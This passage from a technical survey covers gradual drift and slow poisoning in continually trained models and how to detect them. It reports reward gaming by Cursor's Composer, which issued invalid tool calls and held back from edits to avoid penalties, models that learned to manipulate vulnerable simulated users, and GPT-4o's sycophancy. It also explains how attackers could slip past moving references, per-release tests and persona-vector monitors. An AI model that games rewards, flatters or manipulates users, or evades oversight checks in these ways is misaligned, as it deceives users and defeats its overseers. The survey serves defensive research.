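An operator can avoid that drawback by updating the reference, for example by comparing each release with the one before. Suppose some measurable property of the model's answers follows a normal distribution, and each release shifts its average by 0.1 standard deviations. The KL divergence for a shift of d standard deviations is d²/2, so each release is 0.005 nats from its predecessor and would pass a limit of 0.01 nats per release. After 100 releases, the average has moved by 10 standard deviations and the model is 50 nats from the original, although the divergences between successive releases add up to only 0.5 nats.

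KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so when the steps all go in one direction, the divergence from the original is far larger than the sum of the divergences between releases. If the steps had gone up or down at random, the total shift would typically be one standard deviation, and the expected divergence from the original would be 0.5 nats, equal to the sum. An operator who adds up the divergences between releases is therefore assuming that the steps don't tend to go in the same direction.

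The same thing happens with a penalty in the parameters. The table below compares four choices of reference, with b = 0.1, λ = 0.09 and η = 1. The moving average shifts 1% of the way towards the current model each round, and the reset replaces the reference with the current model every 100 rounds.

| Reference | Curvature μ | Drift after 100 rounds | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
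| None | 0.01 | 6.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moving average | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Reset | 0.01 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fixed | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Moving average | 0 | 1.9 | 11 | 101 |
| Reset | 0 | 1.1 | 11 | 111 |

A moving reference slows drift by a factor of about ten here but doesn't change its final size. Once the reference has caught up with the displaced model, the penalty is zero and only the honest pull opposes the push. Centred clipping has the same weakness because its centre follows the previous combined update. The delay may still be useful if it gives an operator time to notice the drift.

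*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a similar result for language models. With reward R and a KL penalty of strength β, the best model is proportional to πₐ · exp(R/β). If the operator makes that model the new reference and trains again, another factor of exp(R/β) comes in, and after k runs the result is proportional to

πₐ · exp(kR/β)

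which is what a single run with a penalty of β/k would give. Ten runs at β = 0.1 therefore end where one run at β = 0.01 would, provided each run reaches its optimum. In the paper's experiments the two approaches did reach similar scores on the reward used in training. But the resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the path that training takes must matter too.

### Language models trained with moving references

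Researchers have adopted moving references because fixed ones hold back learning. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests moving references with DPO, IPO and KTO, three methods that train a model directly on people's preferences between answers. The soft version mixes the current model into the reference at every step, with weight α, and the hard version copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. The table gives the length-corrected percentage of comparisons won by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to judge answers.

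| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

At α = 0.8, the parameters in the reference are on average only a quarter of a step old, so the reference only keeps the model close to its own recent parameters. The models ended further from the original, but at any given large distance they scored higher than models trained with a fixed reference. In another test, however, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates lost more comparisons against ordinary DPO than it won.

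Gorbatovski and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers to 150 provocative prompts. With well-chosen settings, the moving references improved both harmlessness and helpfulness. So a moving reference doesn't by itself weaken safe behaviour when the preference data favour that behaviour. But this was one training run on data that hadn't been tampered with, so it provides little evidence about a long series of updates in which some of the data favour unsafe behaviour.

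In *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), the reference is a running average that moves 1% towards the current model at each step. The researchers train several copies of a model this way, merge them, and move the merged model part of the way back towards the starting point. The result becomes the starting point for the next cycle. If each cycle keeps half of its change and the changes point the same way, ten cycles still add up to five full changes. However, the researchers can also mix the final model with the first one, which does limit the total. They report higher rewards at the same KL divergence for Google's Gemma models.

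*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding and puzzles over eight successive runs. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), but it still came to dominate the loss as training went on, and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model several times, when scores on held-out tests fell or stopped improving, or when the KL divergence suddenly jumped. Scores kept rising, by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles overall. Resetting the reference this way was sensible for their purpose, but when a model learns from strangers, a jump in divergence is a warning, and a reset at that moment removes the evidence from the KL measurement.

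*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the practice. It argues that a penalty towards the original model has to be weak if the model is to improve much, and that periodic resets let the model reach the optimum. But this is the optimum for whatever reward the operator is using, even if attackers have shifted that reward.

Other recent methods relax the anchor in different ways. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) pulls a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model towards a running average of its own parameters while it learns from feedback. *ANCHOR* (2026), designed for agents that continue to learn after training on recorded data, keeps the original model as its reference but gradually weakens the penalty for moving away from it. Agents that began with a penalty of 2.0 at first stayed closer to the original than those that began with 0.5, but the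 difference narrowed as the penalties faded. Such a schedule gives little protection against an attacker who can wait. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), each new reference is a mixture of the current model and a fixed one that the operator has already fine-tuned, so the references move towards a model chosen in advance rather than simply following the current one.

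The experiments by Gorbatovski, Ramé and Liu and their colleagues all used ordinary training data, and they show how much useful learning a fixed reference can block. Because none of them included an attacker, the arithmetic above is the better guide to how far a patient one could take a model whose reference moves.

### Holding some directions more firmly than others

The tenfold loss of honest learning in the bowl example assumes an equally strong spring in every direction. EWC weakens the spring for parameters that have little effect on the model's outputs on the old data, which leaves room for new tasks but also for a slow attack. If a parameter has no effect on those outputs, Fᵢ is zero and the parameter can drift as far as it would with no anchor. A KL penalty has the same gap for changes that appear only on prompts outside its sample.

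To limit slow drift, the curvature table suggests the reverse, with a strong anchor in directions that the honest data barely constrain and a weak one elsewhere. With λ = 0.09 only in directions whose curvature is 0.001 or less, drift in each of them stays near 1.1, and blocking an honest change of 10 raises the loss by at most 0.05. But rare, legitimate knowledge also lies in these directions. When the first honest commuter starts taking the Sunday bus, this anchor would resist the correction almost as strongly as it resisted the attacker. An operator would also have to estimate the curvature of a very large model in many directions.

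Anchoring only chosen behaviours is more practical. The operator collects a set S of prompts, such as requests that the model ought to refuse, and adds

β × the average of KL(π‖πₐ) over the prompts in S

to the loss. The model can then learn freely about everything else. It can also drift freely on everything else, so the protection is only as broad as the list, and nobody can put an attacker's secret trigger on a list without knowing it.

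An operator may instead accept a new anchor only after an audit. This limits drift more than a reset does only if the audit compares the candidate with a fixed reference. Suppose the audit can't detect shifts below 0.1 standard deviations and measures only the change since the last anchor. A hundred approvals could then add up to a shift of nearly 10 standard deviations. If the audit also compares each candidate with the original anchor, it can detect the accumulated shift after a few approvals. This comparison works best for behaviour that should stay the same in every release, because the original may be a poor standard for behaviour the operator meant to change.

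An operator can also add new anchors without discarding the old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues do this with EWC. When the network starts a third task, they keep the springs to its parameters after both earlier tasks. Suppose an operator adds an equally stiff spring at every release. Under a steady push in a free direction, the model first settles at b/λ. Each later spring is attached at that same point and exerts no force there, so the drift never exceeds b/λ. But each added spring also makes the model harder to move. After ten releases in the bowl example, the model would make only μ/(μ + 10λ), or about 1%, of a new honest change.

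### Trusted data instead of a trusted model

FLTrust, one of the defences that PoisonedFL overcame, takes its fixed point from data. It compares each contributor's update uᵢ with u₀, the server's own update from its clean dataset, and gives it a trust score

sᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. The server rescales every update to the length of u₀ and applies the weighted average

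Σ sᵢ · (‖u₀‖/‖uᵢ‖) · uᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Suppose the bus operator's own notes give u₀ = (3, 2). The malicious proposal from the seven-commuter example, (−40, 30), points away from u₀ and scores 0. The six honest proposals score between 0.96 and 1, and the combined update is (3.2, 1.7). Because u₀ is recalculated from the current model, it keeps up with legitimate learning, unlike a saved checkpoint.

In the experiments in *FLTrust* (2020), the server held only 100 clean examples. Across six datasets, with 20% of contributors malicious, attacks meant to ruin accuracy left the error rate at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging with no attack, and backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. The contributors' data still mattered, since a digit recogniser trained on the server's examples alone had a 21% error rate, compared with 5% under FLTrust. The clean data had to be fairly representative.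 The error rate stayed at 8% or less when 40% of the clean examples came from a single digit, but an attack designed for FLTrust raised it to 90% when 80% did.

These were deliberate attacks that ran for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds, but the strongest ones chose new updates each round to oppose that round's honest direction, so they didn't push steadily in one direction. The trust score uses only the current round's updates, and it leaves room for a steady sideways push. A malicious update at 45 degrees to u₀ has a score of 0.71 and, after rescaling, a sideways part 0.71 times as long as u₀. Weighted by its score, the update contributes a sideways push half as long as u₀, before the server divides by the total score. If the clean data don't constrain that direction, later values of u₀ won't correct the push. This would help to explain why PoisonedFL, with its fixed direction and longer runs, succeeded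 when the earlier attacks had failed.

*FLTrust* proves a limit on how far the final model can be from the best one, for any number of malicious contributors, if the loss is strongly convex and the clean data come from the same source as everyone else's. The limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of clean examples, so halving it takes four times the data. It also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is very loose for a large network with 100 clean examples.

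### Rolling back and retraining

An operator who discovers an attack can restore an old checkpoint, but needs to know when the attack began to choose a clean one. In the bowl example without an anchor penalty, a checkpoint saved 100 rounds after the start of the attack contains 63% of the final drift. Even a clean checkpoint will drift the same way again if the malicious contributors remain.

The safe course is to remove them and retrain from the beginning, which asks every remaining contributor to repeat all its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, reduce that work by having the server estimate most of the new updates from stored ones. If a contributor sent gradient ḡ when the poisoned model had parameters w̄, its gradient at the recovering model's parameters ŵ is about

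ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

where H is an estimate of how the contributor's gradient changes as the parameters move. The server asks for exact gradients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also asks a contributor for one whenever the estimate contains an abnormally large value. Over 2,000 rounds the fixed schedule comes to about 222 requests per contributor, a saving of 89%.

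In one test, 40 of 100 contributors had planted a backdoor in a digit recogniser, and the backdoor worked every time. After recovery, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model misread 7% of ordinary digits, the same as after full retraining. Simply replaying the stored updates gave a model little better than guessing, because they were corrections to a different model. Training the poisoned model further on clean data also worked, but it needed about 1,000 examples and did much worse when those examples weren't representative.

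Recovery has its own form of cumulative drift. If each estimated gradient is wrong by at most M, Cao and colleagues prove that, for plain averaging and a strongly convex loss, the recovered model ends no further from a fully retrained one than

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

For small ημ, this is about 2M/μ, twice the displacement that a steady push of size M would cause. Estimation errors that point in the same direction every round add up just as malicious pushes do, which is one reason for computing exact gradients at regular intervals.

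FedRecover needs a list of the malicious contributors, which is hard to obtain when the attack is slow. In most of the tests it still matched full retraining when the list was incomplete, but with plain averaging it fell behind once 40% or more of the attackers were missing from the list. The attackers in these tests acted in every round, but none used a push designed to accumulate unseen. They used either a backdoor or the Fang attack, whose pushes tend to cancel over time. The server must also store every model and every individual update, which takes about 78 terabytes for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones and a model of a million four-byte parameters. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from collecting the individual updates.

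### If the anchor is already compromised

An anchor protects whatever it contains. Suppose an attack had already displaced the model by 10 when the operator saved the checkpoint. If the attack then stops, honest data pull the model towards 0 while the anchor pulls it towards 10. It settles at

10 · λ/(μ + λ)

which is 9 with μ = 0.01 and λ = 0.09. Without the anchor, honest training would have reduced the displacement to 0.5 within 300 rounds. In a free direction the anchor would preserve all of it, and would even restore it if something else disturbed it.

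Restarting each cycle from an early model limits the lasting effect of any one bad cycle. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares this with continuing from the latest model, which it warns may make undesirable behaviour from earlier cycles impossible to unlearn. But restarting discards the useful training done since the early model was saved, and it helps only if that model was clean. The method in *FLTrust* has the same limitation, because it may fail if someone poisons its trusted data. The paper recommends that employees produce and label that data themselves, which is feasible for 100 images of digits. A language model's first checkpoint already reflects far more text than any staff could read, so even if an operator chooses one saved before outsiders began to contribute, they can't be sure that nothing is hidden in it.

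## Detecting gradual change in behaviour

An operator can also use a saved checkpoint to detect behavioural drift, which is gradual change in what a model does. The operator gives the checkpoint and the current model the same tests and compares their answers. The distance between their parameters is easier to calculate, but it is a poor guide to behaviour.

### Large moves that change nothing and small moves that matter

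Suppose a network's prediction for the morning bus, in minutes, is the product of two parameters, each equal to 2. If both change to −2, the parameters have moved a distance of 5.7, but the prediction is still 4 minutes.

A small change to a model's weights can do harm. Suppose a network decides whether to refuse a request using a weighted sum of 10,000 input signals, each 1 or −1. An attacker changes every weight by 0.001, some up and some down, so the weights move a Euclidean distance of only 0.1. On an ordinary input, the changes largely cancel and the sum shifts by about 0.1. On an input whose signals all match the signs of the changes, the sum shifts by 10, which could turn a refusal into compliance.

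In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how well parameter distance works in practice. They finetuned four language models on narrow datasets and saved a version every ten steps. Some datasets, such as risky financial advice, caused emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They labelled a version dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. A detector that used only the size of the parameter change missed 50% of the dangerous versions and flagged 17% of the safe ones.

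### Test suites on every release

The alternative is to ask every release the same set of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how to find out what such a test can detect. One of Kaplan's tests has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task doesn't require. Another model labels each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan tested every model twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. In 38 of 40 cases the difference was within its 95% margin of error, as expected.

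The smallest drop this test had an 80% chance of detecting was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95% of the time, and 8 to 11 points for one that gave it 63% of the time. Detecting drops half as large with the same chance takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a test can detect a drop of 3 points, and each release is half a point worse than the one before. Comparing each release with the previous one would raise an alarm about 8% of the time, only slightly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. After ten releases, the model is 5 points below the anchor checkpoint, and a comparison with the anchor would detect the drop more than 99% of the time. Comparison with the previous release is still useful for finding the update that caused a sudden change, but on its own it can miss gradual decline, as any moving reference can.

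### The cumulative sum test

Judging each release separately, even against the anchor, wastes information. Several slightly unusual scores in a row can be stronger evidence than one very unusual score. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds them up. Let yᵢ be the i-th score, measured in standard deviations from its normal average. The test for an upward shift keeps a running sum,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

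starting from zero, and raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a limit h. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't delay the detection of a later rise.

The allowance k is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and their mean rises by δ, the log-likelihood ratio of the rise to no change for a score y is δ(y − δ/2). This is positive only when y is above δ/2, so only scores above that value are evidence of the rise.

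The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tests a random series whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth value, using k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score y | −1.96 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 2.14 | −0.95 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
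| Sum S | 0 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 2.13 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

The sum passes 5 at the twelfth observation, the fifth since the rise. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not have gone off, and the highest single score came before the rise.

The next table gives the average number of observations before each method raises an alarm. The row for a shift of 0.25 comes from JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, and the other rows appear in both sources.

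| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM has slightly fewer false alarms than the simple alarm and detects shifts of 0.5 and 1 about four times as fast. The simple alarm detects very large shifts faster, so people often use both, according to the textbook chapter.

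These figures assume a sudden shift, but drift builds up gradually. If the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations per round and we ignore noise, CUSUM raises an alarm after 15 rounds, when the total shift is 1.5 standard deviations. The simple alarm takes 31 rounds.

The figures also assume independent, normally distributed scores whose usual average and spread are known. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which examines drift within long conversations, shows how a test can fail when its settings come from a different model. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another. Ordinary conversations in the study began to deteriorate at the first turn, so there was no healthy period from which to estimate normal behaviour. For a continually trained model, the normal average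 should come from the anchor checkpoint, because an average of recent rounds shifts as the model drifts.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

The false-alarm rate of an ordinary significance test applies to a single test. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on fresh data 14 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is just over 50%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that a common rolling test, repeated after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. CUSUM will also raise a false alarm eventually, after an average of 465 observations in the example above.

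An e-process instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each observation multiplies it by a number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% limit, the operator raises an alarm at 20 units.

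Suppose the anchor wrongly complies with 10% of the harmful requests in a test, and the operator bets that this rate has risen to 20%. Each wrongful compliance multiplies the money by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1. If it has risen to 20%, the logarithm of the money grows by about 0.044 per question on average, and it takes about 67 questions to reach 20 units.

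Small changes take much longer to detect. If the rate rises only to 12%, even the best possible bet needs about 1,400 questions.

If the rate stays at 10% for 1,000 questions before doubling, the bettor will have lost nearly everything by then. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) spreads the starting money over many bets, giving the bet that begins at observation τ a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). The shares add up to 1, so the 5% limit still holds. But the bet that begins at the thousandth question starts with only a millionth of a unit and has to grow 20-million-fold.

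Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine e-processes with the restarts of CUSUM. Their method does not assume that scores are normally distributed, but it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one. The table compares the three approaches in this example, using average growth rates.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Questions from change to alarm |
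|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first question | 5% chance of ever having one | about 890 |
| Money spread over all starting times | 5% chance of ever having one | about 380 |
| Restarting bet, alarm at 1,000 units | At least 1,000 questions before one, on average | about 160 |

The example assumes that the operator knows what to bet on. Farran's method learns this from the data, and it adapts more slowly after a long period without change. In simulations, it detected changes about as reliably as the best existing methods, but took substantially longer when a change affected only some kinds of input.

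Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply the idea to a model and its approved baseline. Both answer the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each answer, for instance for toxicity. If the baseline's answer scores b and the current model's scores b′, the test multiplies the money by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to bet. The tolerance ε sets how much change the operator will accept. With ε = 0, Richter and colleagues tested three models whose safety training they had removed by further training. For the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms stayed below 5%.

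### Normal accuracy before a sudden collapse

All these tests measure a model's current behaviour. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that an attacker can keep accuracy close to normal while making the model vulnerable to one later update.

Suppose g is the gradient for the next batch of training data and v is the gradient for a set of test examples. One training step changes the loss on the test examples by about

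−η(v · g)

where η is the learning rate. Normally the two gradients point broadly the same way, so the loss falls. In a hidden phase, the attacker chooses updates that keep accuracy within a normal range but make v · g more and more negative for one particular future batch, the trigger. An ordinary training step on that batch then raises the loss sharply, even if the batch contains only clean data.

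Pang and colleagues tested this in simulated federated learning, using a CIFAR-10 image classifier and clipping updates to a maximum length of 10. After 1,000 hidden steps, the classifier's accuracy was still 82.09%. One step on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%. Without the hidden phase, one poisoned batch under the same clipping limit reduced accuracy only from 83% to 72%.

On MNIST, after 200 hidden steps, one further step reduced accuracy to 22% without clipping and to 51% under the tightest clipping limit tested. A poisoned batch on its own did no harm under that limit, leaving accuracy at 98%.

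Tighter clipping helped on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack, accuracy after the trigger was 70% with a clipping limit of 1 and 81% with a limit of 0.1. However, tight clipping also slows ordinary learning.

The attacker in these tests was powerful because it knew the model's parameters and could choose its updates to offset those of honest contributors. In a second set of experiments, on CIFAR-10, the attacker could make only slight changes to the training images. The final step cut accuracy by about 3 to 12 points when the attacker had altered every image in the hidden phase, and by 2 to 6 points when it had altered a tenth of them.

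An operator could catch the collapse by trying each update on a copy of the model before accepting it. But rejecting the trigger batch would leave the model just as vulnerable to the next batch like it. The operator would need to return to a checkpoint from before the hidden phase, during which nothing had looked wrong.

### Missed changes and false leads

Tests miss drift in behaviours they don't cover. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors. Even if a model gives no bad answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the operator can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that bad answers make up less than about 0.1% of the total. An attacker who knows which behaviours the operator tests can change only the others.

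Combining many tests into one score can also hide drift. In a preliminary experiment by Kaplan, harmful training clearly changed two of seven kinds of behaviour, but the overall score stayed the same.

Legitimate training can also change behaviour enough to set off an alarm. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and another model's by 31 points when its step-by-step reasoning was off. The data contained no attack, but an alarm would still have been justified because safety had declined. Other changes may be improvements the operator wants. A tolerance such as ε prevents alarms about small changes, but it also lets an attacker make changes of that size undetected.

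A change may also come from outside the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in users' prompts, search systems, tools and refusal policies among the possible causes. The model that scores the answers, called the judge, can change too. Li has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Those answers never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected that a new version had replaced the judge in all 60 runs. When stricter instructions made the judge's scores fall, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

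Attackers can also poison a drift detector that learns from incoming data, just as they can poison the network detectors that ANTIDOTE was meant to protect. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, showed that altered samples of harmless software could help malware get past both a malware classifier and its drift detector. However, adding more of these samples sometimes made the attack less successful.

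### Reading a model's internal activity

Some recent methods look for drift inside the model instead of in its answers. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that separates answers showing a trait, such as flattery, from answers that don't. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to monitor and control how training changes a model's character.

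Nghiem and colleagues extended this to seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. For each trait, they instruct the original model to show it and then to show its opposite, and average the activations in each case. If the two averages are h⁺ and h⁻, the trait's direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

They then record the average activations on 115 neutral prompts, h₀ for the original model and hₜ for a later version. The drift in the trait is (hₜ − h₀) · d. The directions and the starting point stay fixed throughout training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports using fixed directions, because persona vectors taken from early in a model's initial training could still steer the finished model.

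Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They tested it on 468 saved versions from training on three other datasets, and compared it with detectors that used other measurements.

| Measurement | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
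| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of parameter change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The method mostly detects misalignment as it appears and seldom predicts it. In 24 training runs where the model became dangerous, the method raised an alarm before the model reached the 6% threshold in four runs, at the saved version where it reached the threshold in 16, and later in four. The method is mainly useful for showing, using few resources, when a full behavioural test is worthwhile.

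It also depends heavily on calibration. The same kind of detector missed every dangerous version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model when applied without adjustment, and 16% of them after calibration on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, and recalibration did not make it reliable, so an operator needs a clean anchor here too.

Kaplan used the code from Nghiem and colleagues to compare a model's internal readings with its answers. The model was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 6,000 medical answers, a varying share of which were subtly harmful. The table shows how far its rate of aligned answers about self-interest fell, in percentage points, below that of the same model trained only on correct advice. The last column gives the internal reading for power-seeking as a share of its value after training on only harmful answers.

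| Harmful share of training answers | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% |

When the model reasoned before answering, the test detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. But the internal readings started rising at 25%, and the answers also showed the change when reasoning was turned off. An operator who tests only the default setting could therefore approve a model that misbehaves when someone shortens its reasoning to save money.

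But the readings also responded to harmless training. Correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the later harmful content did, without making the answers less aligned. In experiments by Nghiem and colleagues, training on safe advice about extreme sports also moved one model's traits 72% as far as dangerous advice did, yet fewer than 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Their detector could usually distinguish safe from dangerous training because it used the pattern across all seven traits, not just the total distance.

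In all these experiments, researchers caused the harmful drift with single training runs on data chosen for that purpose. Nghiem and colleagues do not claim that their method would find a hidden backdoor. An attacker who knew the seven directions could try to push the model at right angles to all of them, so that the readings would hardly change.

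## What is known from deployed models

Researchers used simulations to test almost all the attacks and defences described so far. There is much less evidence about deployed models, and most of it comes from the companies that run them.

### A coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor repeatedly trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions, a method Jackson and colleagues call real-time reinforcement learning. This loop is the closest public match to the update rounds in those simulations. Daily Dose of DS, which publishes online courses, dates the Composer announcement to March 2026. Cursor had already used the method for Tab, its autocomplete model, and reported that each step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

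Jackson and colleagues do not publish the full reward formula, but they say that it draws on users' responses and that part of it depends on the edits the model makes. They also say that most feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. This speed lets Cursor train each version on data from that version or a nearly identical one. They write that using older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

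Before each release, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. To measure the gains for Composer 1.5, Cursor gave different versions to different users. Edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not say how many checkpoints these improvements took.

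Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The model reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In a subtler exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fall steeply if this is left unchecked. The team noticed the behaviour through monitoring and changed the reward. The drift happened without an attack, and it was hard to see in any single answer because asking for clarification is often the right thing to do.

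Jackson and colleagues argue that reward exploitation is a bigger risk with real users than in simulated training, but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done are unforgiving. That safeguard covers only behaviour that users dislike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Cursor's measurements average over all users, so they would hardly change if a model manipulated such a small group.

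Jackson and colleagues mention only one comparison before release, with the previous version. They do not describe a test against a fixed older checkpoint, although Cursor may run one. Such a test could reveal a decline that is too small to detect between successive versions. A release every five hours would mean about 34 a week. If each one were 0.05 percentage points worse on some measure of behaviour, far too little for an ordinary test suite to detect, the model would be 1.7 points worse after a week and about 7 points worse after a month.

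Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three major releases on the same version of CursorBench, where Composer 1 scored 38.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor regularly replaces the benchmark's tasks with harder ones, so old scores would be a poor baseline, but running the old models on the new tasks avoids that problem.

These scores measure coding accuracy, however, and a model can become more accurate while its behaviour gets worse. Cursor tests behaviour separately, such as how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question, but the published comparison of releases does not include these tests. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, existing benchmarks also poorly capture communication style and how much effort a model puts into a task.

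### A sudden change at OpenAI and a gradual one

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted changes in its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sudden one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the problem was clear to OpenAI. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

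There was no attacker in this case either. The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. So small changes that each passed a test added up to a harmful one, but within a single update instead of over many rounds.

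OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch.

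Going back one version worked because the change had been sudden, so the previous version did not have the fault. After a gradual change, the previous version would have nearly as much of the fault as the current one.

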